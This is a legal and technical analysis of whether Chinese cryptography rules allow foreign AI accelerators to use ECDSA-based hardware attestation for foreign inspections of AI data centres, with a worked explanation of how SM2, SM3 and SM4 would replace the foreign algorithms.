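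This scoring explains why officials told Fu and colleagues only that foreign algorithms might lead to failure. However, Article 19 of the 2025 rules lists the use of unappraised techniques as a violation separate from failing the assessment, so a CII operator with a tolerable assessment result could still be breaking the approval rule in Article 9.

The 2021 document is an industry standard. A national version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Testing and evaluation requirements for information system cryptography application* (2023), has applied since April 2024. It has the same main divisions but leaves out the specific requirements for level five. The SCA's testing centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it, so it is good evidence of how the regulators want assessors to work.

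CII may soon have a more specific standard. On 20 November 2026 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published a draft on cryptography in CII, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The draft contains general, technical, management, security assurance and implementation requirements, and is meant to guide operators, regulators and outside assessors. In its 2023 implementation guide, the SCA already tells operators to add any CII requirements that go beyond GB/T 39786, so the new standard would enter their plans even if it remained formally voluntary. The standard would also be a sensible place to settle the status of cryptography inside processors, and the committee can still add a clause on it.

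### Fines and inspections

Authorities first order an operator to correct the violation and issue a warning. They fine the operator if it refuses or the circumstances are otherwise serious. Outside critical information infrastructure, they can also fine an operator if the violation damages network security.

| Operator | Violation | Fine on operator (yuan) | Fine on responsible manager (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
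| CII operator | Unappraised techniques, uncertified products or services, or a missing or failed assessment | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Other network operator | Failure to use cryptography as the MLPS requires (Article 62 of the regulations) | 10,000 to 100,000 | 5,000 to 50,000 |

The SCA's assessment measures apply the higher range of fines to any operator of an important network that skips the assessment, or fails it and makes no changes, whether or not the network is CII. A level-three AI centre could therefore be fined a million yuan for skipping the assessment. Its operator might contest the fine, since Article 60 of the State Council's regulations reserves the higher range for CII. Under the regulations, state bodies that run networks do not pay these fines, but their officials can face disciplinary measures instead.

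A million yuan, about 139,000 dollars, is a small sum for a company that runs a large AI centre. The order to correct is more serious, because an operator cannot replace the keys and algorithms in a finished chip. Depending on what the SCA accepted as a correction, the operator might have to disable attestation or remove the accelerators.

According to its September 2025 list of inspection items, the SCA may inspect any network that must use commercial cryptography to check whether its algorithms, protocols and key management mechanisms meet the conditions for review and appraisal. Inspectors normally choose targets at random, and the SCA inspects the same target at most twice a year unless it has a specific lead or the operator asks for a visit. A publicised arrangement with foreign inspectors could easily produce such a lead.

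### Does the rule cover cryptography built into a processor?

The wording of Article 9 in the 2025 rules favours a strict reading. It covers the techniques that the infrastructure "uses" (使用), regardless of who selected them or why. An accelerator computes hashes and checks signatures every time it starts, so a facility containing one arguably uses the algorithms involved. The regulations' definition of commercial cryptography also covers any technique for authentication. The strict reading makes sense as security policy, because an attacker who can defeat the chip's firmware check can undermine every protection above it.

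The opposing argument began with the "core function" test. In a letter of March 2000, the authorities had limited the old regulations to products whose core function was encryption. The test was still in use in 2015, when Li and Liu included it in their account of which products needed a certificate. They gave hardware security modules, smart card chips, USB tokens and TPM chips as examples, and said the scheme did not affect software or firmware products.

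The core-function test very probably stopped being a legal limit on what counts as cryptography with the 2020 reform. The letter interpreted regulations that the State Council has since rewritten. In its 2020 note on the revision, the SCA gave a clear definition of the scope of control as a reason for the changes, and the State Council then left core function out of its definition. Even if the test were revived, it would not exclude every form of attestation from control. A TPM on a server's circuit board fails the test by Li and Liu's own account, and an accelerator's security processor might also fail if the authorities assessed it separately from the chip around it.

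Even without the old test, Article 39 of the regulations can be read narrowly, as completing Article 38. The techniques "used" would then be those with which the operator meets its duty to protect the facility. Article 60 supports this reading because it treats breaches of both articles as a failure to "use commercial cryptography as required" or to carry out the assessment.

The SCA's 2024 explanatory note is stronger evidence, because it describes unappraised techniques as a problem in only a few systems. Server processors, network cards and storage drives commonly contain foreign cryptography for checking their own firmware. Under the strict reading, any CII facility with such parts would have been using unappraised techniques, and the SCA could hardly have described the problem as limited to a few systems. The SCA was arguing for new rules in the note and may have understated the problem,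 but it would be odd for a regulator to overlook a violation present in almost every server room.

Assessment practice also fits the narrow reading. Assessors start from the operator's plan and examine the objects that fulfil each requirement, such as a communication channel, an application or a cryptography product. Shanghai's guide uses application software as its example of an important executable program and suggests protecting it with a signature verification server or a cryptographic server. An assessor who followed that advice would examine the added server and might not check how an accelerator verifies its firmware.

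Kuai Keji (2026), a technology news outlet, reports on a draft mandatory national standard for cars in *汽车密码新国标公开征求意见*. Cars would have to verify their firmware, bootloader, operating system and key applications cryptographically at every start, and testers would replace each component in turn to see whether the car detects the change. Regulators evidently write an explicit rule when they want to govern a device's start-up checks, and the CII rules contain none. But the draft also treats those checks as an application of cryptography, which makes it harder to argue that they are merely a feature of the processor.

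On balance, the narrow reading is more convincing for cryptography that a chip applies only to itself, but much less convincing once the operator uses attestation. To serve a foreign inspector, the operator must enable the function, give the inspector access and send signed reports out of the facility. These are deliberate uses of cryptography, and they resemble the communications that GB/T 39786 covers. The operator could reply that the reports fall outside the duty in Article 38 because they protect the inspector's interests and not the facility. This argument is reasonable for the signature, but it fails for the encrypted session, which protects the facility's own data as it leaves.

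The two readings have the following effects on the accelerator's scheme in a CII facility, assuming that none of its foreign techniques has passed appraisal:

| Part | Strict reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Unlawful | Lawful for the chip's start-up checks; doubtful in reports to the inspector |
| Report signature | Unlawful | Lawful while dormant; doubtful once the inspector relies on it |
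| Device certificate chain | Unlawful as a key management mechanism, at least for the keys in the facility | Same as the report signature |
| Firmware-signing key | Unlawful, since the chip verifies the signature in the facility | Lawful, unless the operator relies on it to meet the requirement on executable programs |
| Encrypted session | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The strict reading goes too far in the fourth row. If checking a foreign firmware signature were unlawful, operators could not run a foreign accelerator in CII even with attestation switched off, because the chip will not start without the check. For an agreement on AI, the second and third rows matter more. The strict reading makes both parts unlawful, and the narrow reading is unclear once inspectors rely on the reports, so an operator would be taking a risk by acting on its own interpretation.

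The session is the easiest part to change because it does not have to run inside the accelerator. The operator could send the signed report through a certified Chinese gateway that uses appraised algorithms, without changing the chip or its keys. A gateway at the other end would remove the outer encryption, and the inspector would then check the original ECDSA signature. This would fix the one part that fails under both readings, if the inspector accepted Chinese equipment for the connection.

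The operator could ask the SCA for a written reply on how Article 9 applies to the signature and its certificate chain, but the reply would not have the force of the rules. Only a formal interpretation from the three authorities that jointly issued the 2025 rules would have that force. Either would need to cover the manufacturer's keys as well as the algorithms, because Article 9 lists key management separately. If a reply permitted only ECDSA, the operator's endorsement key would still come from a mechanism that the SCA had never appraised.

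## Product certification and the requirement to use SM algorithms

If the SCA approved a foreign attestation mechanism for critical information infrastructure (CII), the operator would still need a certified product to run it on. The most direct official statement that products must use the SM algorithms is a note under the list of products eligible for certification.

### How a product gets its certificate

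On 11 May 2020 the SCA and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued a catalogue of cryptography products and the rules for certifying them. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by Covington's lawyers, this change ended compulsory approval for each type and model. The legal basis for the change is Article 25 of the Cryptography Law, in which the National People's Congress encourages companies to have their cryptography tested and certified "on a voluntary basis".

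The two regulators publish the catalogue and the rules together. Certification bodies overseen by the market regulator issue the certificates, and laboratories accredited by the SCA do the testing. Under the SCA's 2023 measures, a laboratory's accreditation lasts five years. The laboratory and its affiliates may not make or sell cryptography products other than test tools, and the laboratory may not recommend particular products to its clients.

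The SCA's certification rules set out five steps:

1. **Application.** The manufacturer submits technical documents and describes its production, quality control and security arrangements.
2. **Type testing.** The certification body chooses the standards and the laboratory, which tests samples of the product. The samples must match what the factory actually makes.
3. **Factory inspection.** Inspectors check whether the plant can produce the product securely and consistently.
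4. **Decision.** The certification body issues the certificate or gives the manufacturer time to correct faults.
5. **Supervision.** Inspectors may return unannounced and take samples from the factory or the market. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

A certificate lasts five years, and the manufacturer applies for renewal in the last six months. It must also apply for an amendment whenever the product changes, and the certification body decides whether to test again. This could be a burden for accelerator manufacturers, because the catalogue counts firmware as part of a cryptographic module and they update firmware often. A manufacturer might fix a security flaw within days and then wait for the certification body to accept the new version. An inspector's reference value would also have to be updated for each new version. The rules allow one certificate to cover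 several versions if the manufacturer explains how they differ.

### Where attestation hardware appears in the catalogue

The SCA's first catalogue has 22 entries, each with the standards that a product must meet. Several of them correspond to parts of the accelerator's scheme:

| Part of the scheme | Closest entry | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement and signing in a separate module | 17, trusted computing platforms | GM/T 0011, 0012, 0058 and 0028 |
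| Measurement and signing in a security chip | 20, security chips | GM/T 0008 |
| Security processor inside the accelerator | 22, other cryptographic modules | GM/T 0028 |
| Device certificate chain | 18, certificate systems | GM/T 0034 |
| Encrypted session | 5 and 6, VPN products and gateways | GM/T 0022 to 0025, and 0028 |

Item 17, the closest to attestation, covers products that support a computing platform's integrity, the trustworthiness of its identity and the security of its data, mainly the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) and its service software. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) would have to meet the TCM's interface standard, GM/T 0012, to be certified under this item. Certifying a TPM under item 20 would probably be easier, because that item covers any chip that contains cryptographic algorithms and can manage keys, and its only standard is a general set of test criteria for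 security chips.

Item 22 is the catch-all for software, hardware, firmware and combinations of them. An accelerator's security processor fits this description, but the rules normally define a certificate's scope by product model, so it is unclear whether a certification body would certify only part of a chip. Item 4 covers PCI-E cards that perform cryptographic operations, and many accelerators are PCI-E cards, but its standards suit cards that provide cryptographic services to a computer, which accelerators do not do.

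GM/T 0034 is explicitly for certificate systems "based on" SM2, so a manufacturer's ECDSA certificate issuer could not meet it. The firmware-signing key has no entry of its own, but a laboratory testing the chip would presumably examine how it checks firmware signatures.

The regulators have since added to the catalogue twice. USITO's *SAMR and SCA released Commercial Cryptography Products Certification Catalogue (2nd Batch)* dates the second batch to 13 July. SESEC places it in 2022 and reports that it added six categories, including trusted modules, random number generators and cloud cryptography. The third batch, of 19 March 2025, added four. One of these, modules for the remote-login protocol SSH, could matter if inspectors connected to the accelerators over SSH.

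The standards can also change without a new batch, because the first catalogue generally requires the latest version of each. Digital Policy Alert records a consultation from December 2025 to February 2026 on a draft national standard for cryptographic modules. The draft has four security levels and covers embedded firmware. For item 22, the catalogue cites the industry standard GM/T 0028, so the national standard would affect that item only if the regulators adopted it there or aligned the two standards.

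### Are the SM algorithms compulsory?

The Cryptography Law names no algorithm, and manufacturers do not have to seek certification. But the first note to the 2020 catalogue requires certified products to use algorithms that meet the state's cryptography requirements. It lists the standards for ZUC (a Chinese stream cipher), SM2, SM3, SM4 and SM9 (which uses a person's or device's identity as the public key). The list ends with 等, which can mean "and others" or just mark the end of a list. SESEC translates the equivalent note in the third batch as "including but not limited to".

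SHA-256 and ECDSA are unlikely to qualify under "and others". The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards' *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026) lists five algorithms in the "current commercial cryptographic algorithm system", the same five as in the note. The institute runs the secretariat for China's commercial cryptography standards, so its list is good evidence of what officials now accept. The open wording is more useful for future Chinese algorithms, or for a technique that the SCA has specifically appraised.

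When the State Council revised its regulations, lawyers were unsure whether Chinese algorithms would be mandatory in some cases. *The Evolution and Regulation of Commercial Cryptography* (Mok, 2023), which introduced an analysis by Casper Sek of the law firm Jingtian & Gongcheng, listed this among the critical issues still unclear and predicted that regulators would clarify it in due course.

Regulators have required CII operators to use SM algorithms only indirectly. The SCA's 2025 rules require these operators to use certified products, and the regulators repeated the algorithm note in the third batch that same year. An operator who follows both rules has to buy products that use SM algorithms, though neither rule explicitly orders operators to use SM2 or SM3. The draft national standard on cryptography in CII may be more explicit, but ChinaTechNews does not mention particular algorithms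 in its report on the draft. It quotes a reminder from Beijing's cyber police that these operators must deploy cryptography, but the reminder does not address which algorithms they should use.

The SM algorithms are therefore compulsory for a product that needs a certificate, and in practice for most cryptography that a CII operator buys to protect its system. At level three of the multi-level protection scheme, an operator that uses foreign algorithms loses points in the assessment and may fail it. Operators of ordinary private networks have no general duty to use SM algorithms. The note also would not apply to an accelerator that the SCA did not regard as a cryptography product.

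The list of accepted algorithms will also change. In February 2025 the institute began a search for new public-key, hash and block-cipher algorithms, partly because quantum computers threaten the present ones. It accepted public-key and hash proposals from October 2025 until the end of April 2026, and encouraged international cooperation on their design. A manufacturer that builds SM2 into a chip now may therefore have to support a successor while the chip is still in use. An inspection agreement that named SM2 would have the same problem.

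### When certification stops being voluntary

Article 26 of the law makes certification a condition of sale only for products in the catalogue of critical network equipment and specialised cybersecurity products. English-language accounts often confuse this list with the separate certification catalogue. SESEC, for instance, first describes the certification catalogue as a list of products subject to mandatory certification, citing Articles 26, 27 and 36. Later in the same article, it more accurately calls the scheme a national voluntary certification and says that the need for a certificate depends on what users request.

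The Cyberspace Administration and three other authorities updated that second list in July 2023. It covers four kinds of network equipment and 34 kinds of security product, none of which is a security chip or a trusted module. It includes rack servers only if they have at least eight CPUs, each with at least 14 cores, and at least 256 gigabytes of memory. A typical AI server has two CPUs and eight accelerators, so it falls below the threshold. The list also includes public-key infrastructure, which could affect a manufacturer that sold a certificate system to a Chinese data centre.

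The authorities could add security chips to the list of products that require certification without amending the law. Certification would then be a condition of sale throughout China, including for private networks that currently have no duty to use SM algorithms. Under Article 36, the market regulator can confiscate uncertified products and the income from them. It can also impose a fine of one to three times that income if the income is 100,000 yuan or more, or a fine of 30,000 to 100,000 yuan if the income is less. These penalties apply to whoever sells or provides the product, so a foreign manufacturer or its Chinese distributor would bear the risk.

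CII is the second route, and the most important one for an AI centre, because the duty to use certified products there applies whether or not the product is on the Article 26 list. Customers can also require certification when the law does not. SESEC reports that banks and other financial organisations require certificates for the products they buy, that carmakers increasingly do, and that other sectors do not yet. A mandatory national standard is another route, and the car industry has a current example.

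### The 2026 draft standard for cars

On 21 August 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft mandatory standard on cryptography in vehicles. According to USITO (2026), it applies to passenger and goods vehicles, and the comment period ran until 20 October. The draft requires a car to check its firmware at start-up and to verify the authenticity and integrity of each software update, Kuai Keji reports. These two functions resemble those of the measurement chain and the firmware-signing key in an accelerator.

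The draft's rule on algorithms is fairly loose. Gasgoo's *Mandatory National Standard on Cryptographic Application in Automobile Opens for Public Comments* (2026) reports that carmakers may not use self-developed or proprietary algorithms that lack "standardization verification or regulatory approval". None of the published reports on the draft mentions an SM algorithm. ECDSA and SHA-256 are not proprietary and have been standards for decades, so they would probably satisfy this rule unless the final text counts only Chinese standards.

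An existing mandatory standard on vehicle cybersecurity supports that reading because it allows carmakers to use foreign cryptography. Bao Yue works at a testing centre of CATARC, the vehicle research group that led the drafting of the new standard. In slides on compliance, Bao (2025) quotes the existing standard's requirements that carmakers use public, published and valid algorithms and that their cryptographic modules meet international, national or industry standards. A carmaker can use a module that meets none of these standards if it explains why this is reasonable. A draft guide to the existing standard lists the Chinese commercial cryptography certificate and the American FIPS certificate as examples of acceptable certificates for core components.

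Bao also presented a survey of 37 companies, mostly carmakers and their suppliers, including Tesla, BMW and Toyota. The figures below are the shares that reported using each algorithm:

| Vehicle system | SM2 | SM3 | SM4 | AES | RSA-2048 | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telematics unit, which links the car to the cloud | 65% | 45% | 40% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Unit for communication with other cars and the road | 55% | 50% | 45% | 45% | 30% | 35% |
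| Automated driving system | 25% | 25% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| In-vehicle gateway | 20% | 20% | 20% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Chassis control | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 55% | 60% |

SM algorithms are common in the parts of a car that communicate with outside systems, but rare in its internal systems. Some companies use both SM and foreign algorithms in the same part. A rule that allowed only SM algorithms would force most of the car industry to redesign its automated driving systems and gateways, which may explain why the drafters chose looser wording. AI centres are in a similar position because they use many foreign components.

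The supporting standards could still be stricter. Bao lists 11 standards that the cryptography industry's standards committee planned, including those for gateways, driving-data recorders and automated driving controllers. If they specify SM algorithms, type approval could continue to allow foreign algorithms while customers and testing bodies expected Chinese ones. Bao's centre is accredited to test cryptography products and has a commercial interest in more testing, but the survey's results do not obviously serve that interest.

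### Could a foreign manufacturer get a certificate?

The certification rules have no nationality requirement. A foreign chip manufacturer could apply, send samples to a Chinese laboratory and admit inspectors to its factory. All five algorithms are published and have been adopted into ISO/IEC standards, so the manufacturer would not have to license a secret design, but it would have to build the algorithms into the chip. A finished accelerator whose security processor can sign only with ECDSA could not meet the catalogue's note.

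Article 21 of the Cryptography Law requires the authorities to treat companies in commercial cryptography equally, including foreign-invested ones, and forbids officials from forcing the transfer of cryptographic technology. This would help a manufacturer whose SM2 chip passed every test but was refused a certificate because of who owns the company, but not one that wanted a certificate for ECDSA, because the algorithm note applies to Chinese companies as well. The note does burden foreign manufacturers more, since their products for every other market use different algorithms, but equal treatment under Article 21 most naturally means applying the same standard to everyone. The article's reference to foreign-invested companies also fits a Chinese subsidiary better than a manufacturer with no presence in China.

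Article 31 of the law bans officials from demanding source code or other proprietary information about cryptography from companies or from testing and certification bodies. The SCA repeated the ban in its 2023 measures on laboratories. An official therefore cannot lawfully obtain a manufacturer's firmware through the laboratory. But the ban does not expressly stop a laboratory or certification body from asking for technical material that a test needs, and a manufacturer must supply technical documents to apply at all. Testing and certification bodies have a duty of confidentiality under Article 25 and can lose their qualifications for serious breaches. An American chip company might not find this sufficient, particularly if its own government restricted what it could disclose.

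SESEC says the scheme has many "indigenous requirements" and is difficult in practice for products from non-Chinese companies. It gives no example of a foreign security chip with a certificate, and it is unclear whether any has one. A Chinese subsidiary or a joint venture might have a better chance, since it could adapt the chip for China and deal with the laboratory directly.

Product certification would also not settle who may hold the manufacturer's root key, because the catalogue's note restricts algorithms and does not require the holder to be a Chinese company. A foreign manufacturer could in principle issue SM2 certificates from abroad for a certified chip, and an inspector could verify the resulting signatures with published algorithms. The operator would then have to justify the foreign root key under the key management rules.

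## How attestation works with SM2, SM3 and SM4

To get a Chinese certificate for an accelerator, a manufacturer would have to replace ECDSA with SM2, SHA-256 or SHA-384 with SM3, and AES with SM4. The inspector would still send a nonce, receive a signed report and follow a certificate chain. Most of the work would be in the chip. A firmware update can replace some algorithms, but others are built into the silicon.

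### The three algorithms and their foreign counterparts

| Algorithm | Job in attestation | Size | Usual foreign counterpart | ISO/IEC standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM2 | Signatures | 256-bit private key, 512-bit signature | ECDSA: 256-bit key and 512-bit signature, or 384-bit key and 768-bit signature | 14888-3:2018 |
| SM3 | Hashing | 256-bit digest | SHA-256 or SHA-384: 256-bit or 384-bit digest | 10118-3:2018 |
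| SM4 | Encryption | 128-bit key, 128-bit block | AES: 128-, 192- or 256-bit key, 128-bit block | 18033-3, amendment of 2021 |

The ISO/IEC numbers come from the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards. For SM2, the institute lists only the signature algorithm, although SM2 also includes public-key encryption and a key exchange.

Each SM algorithm comes in only one size, and none matches the larger sizes of SHA-384 or AES-256. Finding two inputs with the same digest by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts for SM3 and 2^192 for SHA-384. Both are far beyond what is feasible, but a foreign government whose rules require the larger sizes might still object.

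SM4 would protect the session between the chip and the inspector. Yang (2021), in *ShangMi (SM) Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3*, describes how to run TLS 1.3, the protocol behind secure websites, with all three algorithms. The body that maintains TLS does not endorse this use, but the description is public, so an inspector could build compatible software from it. That software might not connect to a certified Chinese gateway, because those gateways follow separate Chinese protocol standards. Yang also writes that the Chinese government requires SM2, but this is too broad, because operators of ordinary private networks do not have to use it.

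### Signing a report with SM2

SM2 uses points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a prime p. A rule for adding two points gives a third, and adding k copies of a fixed point G gives kG. This is quick to compute, but on a well-chosen 256-bit curve nobody knows a practical way to work back from kG to k. The multiples of G repeat after n steps, so SM2 does calculations with k modulo n. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point P = dG.

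The chip first hashes the signer's identity data together with the message M, which here contains the nonce and the register value:

Z = SM3( length of ID ‖ ID ‖ a ‖ b ‖ G ‖ P )

e = SM3( Z ‖ M )

It then picks a secret random number k, computes kG and takes that point's x-coordinate, x1. The signature is the pair (r, s):

r = e + x1 mod n

s = (1 + d)^-1 (k − r·d) mod n

The power −1 means the inverse modulo n, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by 1 + d. The chip starts again with a new k in the rare cases where r = 0, s = 0 or r + k = n.

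The inspector recomputes e from the report and the public key, and then calculates:

t = r + s mod n

(x, y) = sG + tP

The signature is valid if (e + x) mod n equals r. This works because P = dG and t = r + s, so sG + tP = (s + t·d)G = (s(1 + d) + r·d)G. The formula for s makes s(1 + d) equal to k − r·d, so the sum reduces to kG, the chip's original point. The inspector recovers that point without learning k or d.

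The arithmetic is easy to follow on a small curve, such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with G = (5, 1) and n = 19. If the private key is d = 7, the public key is P = 7G = (0, 6). Suppose e = 5 and the chip picks k = 3.

1. The point kG is 3G = (10, 6), so x1 = 10.
2. r = 5 + 10 = 15.
3. 1 + d = 8, and its inverse modulo 19 is 12, because 8 × 12 = 96 = 5 × 19 + 1.
4. k − r·d = 3 − 105 = −102, which is 12 modulo 19.
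5. s = 12 × 12 = 144, which is 11 modulo 19.

The chip sends the signature (r, s) = (15, 11). The inspector computes t = 15 + 11 = 26, which is 7 modulo 19. Then sG = 11G = (13, 10), and tP = 49G, which also equals 11G. Their sum is 22G = 3G = (10, 6). The inspector adds e, which is 5, to the x-coordinate, 10, and gets 15, which matches r. If the operator altered the register value after the chip had signed it, e would change, perhaps to 6. The inspector would then get 16 and reject the report.

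ECDSA combines the same values differently, with r = x1 mod n and s = k^-1 (e + r·d) mod n. The numbers above would give r = 10 and s = 6. Software that supports only ECDSA would reject the SM2 signature (15, 11), even with the same key on the same curve, so the inspector needs new verification software as well.

In both schemes, anyone who learns k can calculate the private key d. Rearranging SM2's formula for s gives d = (k − s)(r + s)^-1 mod n, which in the example is 11 × 11 = 121, or 7 modulo 19. A manufacturer that built a predictable random number generator into the chip could work out the attestation key from a single report and forge all later ones.

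The signer and verifier must use the same identity data (ID), or a genuine signature will fail verification. According to Yang, certificates usually use the string 1234567812345678, but certificate issuers may choose others, and TLS connections use a different string. An agreement on inspections would need to specify which ID to use.

### Attestation in the Chinese standard

The SCA specifies attestation with a Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) in GM/T 0011-2023, the SCA's *Trusted computing* (2023), which took effect in June 2024. The algorithm standards it cites as essential are those for SM2, SM3 and SM4, with no foreign algorithm among them. The SCA splits the root of trust into three:

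1. The **root of trust for measurement** is the starting point for hashing the system's components. Its core is the code that runs first after a reset.
2. The **root of trust for storage** holds the measured values. The TCM can serve this purpose because outside software cannot reach its internal storage without authorisation.
3. The **root of trust for reporting** signs selected contents of the TCM for outsiders. It depends on an identity tied to the endorsement key (EK).

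The producer guarantees that the first code is correct, so a Chinese platform depends on its manufacturer in the same way as a foreign one. The standard also distinguishes six kinds of attestation:

| Kind | Who vouches | For what | Equivalent in the inspector's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outside party | The TCM is genuine | EK certificate |
| 2 | An outside party | The platform contains a genuine TCM and a root of trust for measurement | Certificate for the whole accelerator or server |
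| 3 | A certificate issuer | A key pair is protected by the TCM | Certificate for the attestation key (AK) |
| 4 | The platform | Another key pair is protected by the TCM | AK's signature on a description of that key |
| 5 | The platform | The firmware and software are in a particular state | The signed report |
| 6 | An outside party | A measurement belongs to particular firmware or software | Signed reference value |

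Only kinds 4 and 5 come from the platform itself. An outside party, usually the manufacturer or a certificate issuer, must sign the other four, and switching to SM2 does not determine who that party should be.

For the report, the platform must give the verifier the requested register values and sign them with the AK. It can also supply an event log. In GM/T 0012-2020, the SCA's *Trusted computing* (2020), each log entry records at least what took the measurement, what it measured, the old and new register values, the measurement and the time. The registers follow the same rule as in the inspector's scheme, so the inspector can replay the log and check that it ends at the signed value. If an operator had removed an entry, the replay would end at a different value.

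The 2020 standard, in its English translation, says that the platform "can" sign the register values, while the 2023 standard requires the signature. Older Chinese modules that offer attestation may therefore not have been required to provide this signature, which is the part a remote verifier needs most.

The platform must release the register values without authorisation, but GM/T 0011 requires authorisation to use the AK, so an operator could let an inspector read the values and withhold the signature. The inspector would notice the missing signature, but an agreement would need to treat it as a failed inspection and require the operator to authorise signing.

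To guard against forged reports, the standard has the TCM begin each message it assembles with a special value. The TCM may also use the AK to sign a digest of outside data, but the caller must then present a ticket from the TCM showing that the underlying message does not begin with that value.

Inspectors should also ask whether the EK is revocable, because the operator might be able to destroy a revocable key, while nobody can destroy an irrevocable one. The EK is not allowed to leave the TCM in either case. If the operator destroyed it, the module would no longer match its EK certificate. That would not let the operator forge a report, but it could interrupt inspections until someone certified a new key.

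### TPM 2.0 and the SM algorithms

wolfSSL's *Differences Between TPM 1.2 and TPM 2.0* lists RSA and SHA-1 as required in the older TPM 1.2 and AES as optional, so a chip that followed that version could not drop RSA or SHA-1, both foreign algorithms. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, designed TPM 2.0 so that manufacturers could choose algorithms from a separate registry. The revision notes in its *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) record that references to that registry replaced algorithms in the specification's data structures.

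The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) lists all three SM algorithms. According to its change history, a January 2020 revision updated their references to Chinese and ISO/IEC standards and extended the listed uses of SM2. Version 1.83 of the TPM specification then added SM2 encryption and decryption, following a proposal from the group's Greater China members. The latest version of the group's *TPM 2.0 Library* is 185, from March 2026.

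China's GM/T 0012 standard evidently follows the same model as TPM 2.0. Its command groups for sessions, objects, signatures, measurements and authorisation closely match those of TPM 2.0, and the command names are similar, such as TCM2_Startup for TPM2_Startup. The main difference is the choice of algorithms. A TPM maker could probably reuse much of its design for a TCM, but software written for one would need changes to work with the other.

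A given chip may lack an algorithm that is in the registry. In the manual for tpm2-tools, a common set of TPM programs, *Supported Hash Algorithms* lists SM3 as an option and SHA-256 as the default, and warns that a particular TPM may not support every entry. Nationz, a chip company in Shenzhen, sells TPM 2.0 chips that include SM2, SM3 and SM4. For any other model, the buyer should query the chip for its list of algorithms before relying on the data sheet's claim of TPM 2.0 compliance.

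Software TPMs are easier to extend because they have no fixed hardware to work around. The small patch *tpm2 add SM3 and SM4 support* adds the two algorithms to one of them by changing 19 files, with 351 lines added and 51 removed.

### What firmware can change and what is fixed in silicon

Three parts of an accelerator normally cannot change after manufacture:

- **The boot code's signature check.** The first code is in read-only memory and contains the algorithm that verifies the next piece of firmware. If it knows only RSA or ECDSA, the manufacturer must sign that piece with RSA or ECDSA for as long as the chip is in use.
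- **The fused key hash.** The factory burns a hash of the firmware-signing public key into one-time fuses. The boot code compares the key supplied with the firmware against this hash. An SM2 key would have a different hash, and the boot code would refuse it.
- **The hardware hash engine.** This circuit computes SHA-256 or SHA-384 quickly and cannot be reprogrammed to compute SM3.

Firmware can compute SM3 without such an engine, but more slowly. If a small security processor hashed 5 megabytes a second, 50 megabytes of firmware would add ten seconds to each start, which is tolerable for a server that restarts once a month.

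A harder problem is that SM3 code delivered with the first piece of firmware cannot measure that piece before it runs. The firmware could hash itself afterwards, but malicious firmware could record the approved digest instead. The inspector would still depend on the boot code's foreign signature check for this first step, even if every value in the report was an SM3 digest and the report was signed with SM2.

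NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a module for robots and other machines that combines a processor with a small AI accelerator, has a TPM implemented in firmware. A customer asked in a thread on the company's developer forum whether this TPM supports the SM algorithms. The replies did not settle the question. One was machine-generated, and the other only pointed to the addition of SM2 encryption in version 1.83 of the specification. If Orin lacks the algorithms, the general design of a firmware TPM suggests the following:

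| Part of Orin's attestation | Replaceable with SM? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Hash for the TPM's registers | Yes | TPM firmware rebuilt with SM3 |
| Report signature | Yes | TPM firmware rebuilt with SM2, and a new AK |
| Endorsement key | Yes, but not by firmware alone | A new SM2 key and a new certificate from an issuer |
| Encrypted session | Yes | Software outside the TPM |
| Boot code's signature check | No | A new chip |
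| Fused key hash | No, once burned | A new chip |

A TPM 2.0 derives its endorsement key from a secret seed, and it can derive keys for different algorithms from the same seed. The manufacturer can therefore add an endorsement key for another algorithm without putting a new secret into the chip.

Data-centre accelerators are harder to adapt to SM2. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, for instance, sign their attestation reports with 384-bit ECDSA over SHA-384 digests, using a device identity installed at the factory. Only NVIDIA could add SM2 to the security firmware, if the hardware allows it, because the chip only runs firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A certified TCM on the server's motherboard would not solve this by itself, since it can only record what the accelerator reports about its own firmware.

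Under the narrow reading of the approval rule for critical information infrastructure (CII), a manufacturer could meet much of the requirement without a new chip. The parts that cannot be changed are mostly the chip's own start-up checks, which that reading does not cover. It does cover the parts that an operator deliberately uses for inspections, namely the report signature and the session, but firmware or outside software might be able to convert these to SM algorithms. Under the strict reading, the manufacturer would need a new chip, because a single foreign signature check in the boot code would be a violation. It is also unclear whether a laboratory would certify a module that uses SM algorithms in its later stages but not in its boot code.

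### Does a foreign verifier have reason to distrust SM2 and SM3?

Yang wrote in 2021 that there were no known weak keys for SM2, SM3 or SM4 and that nobody had found security issues in them. Yang worked at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, so the statement is informed but hardly independent. ISO/IEC standardisation is somewhat stronger evidence that the algorithms are secure, though not proof, because experts from other countries could examine them and object.

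The best independent evidence on SM3's security comes from attempts to break it. In 2013, Mendel, Nad and Schläffer of Graz University of Technology found practical collisions (two inputs with the same digest) for a version of SM3 reduced from 64 steps to 20. The same team reached 28 of 64 steps for SHA-256 that year. SM3 therefore held up at least as well against similar methods, though the comparison slightly favors SM3 because cryptographers had spent many more years refining attacks on SHA-256 and its relatives. SM3's lead designer, Wang Xiaoyun of Tsinghua University, is known abroad for breaking older Western hash functions, including MD5.

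SM2 rests on the same mathematical problem as ECDSA, so a general method for solving that problem would break both. The specific worry is SM2's curve. Yang lists the curve's constants, including a 256-bit value for b, without explaining how the designers chose them. Anyone can test the curve for known weaknesses, but a designer who knew of a secret one could have picked a curve that has it. The American curve P-256 raises the same suspicion about the United States, because its constants come from a seed that the National Security Agency never explained.

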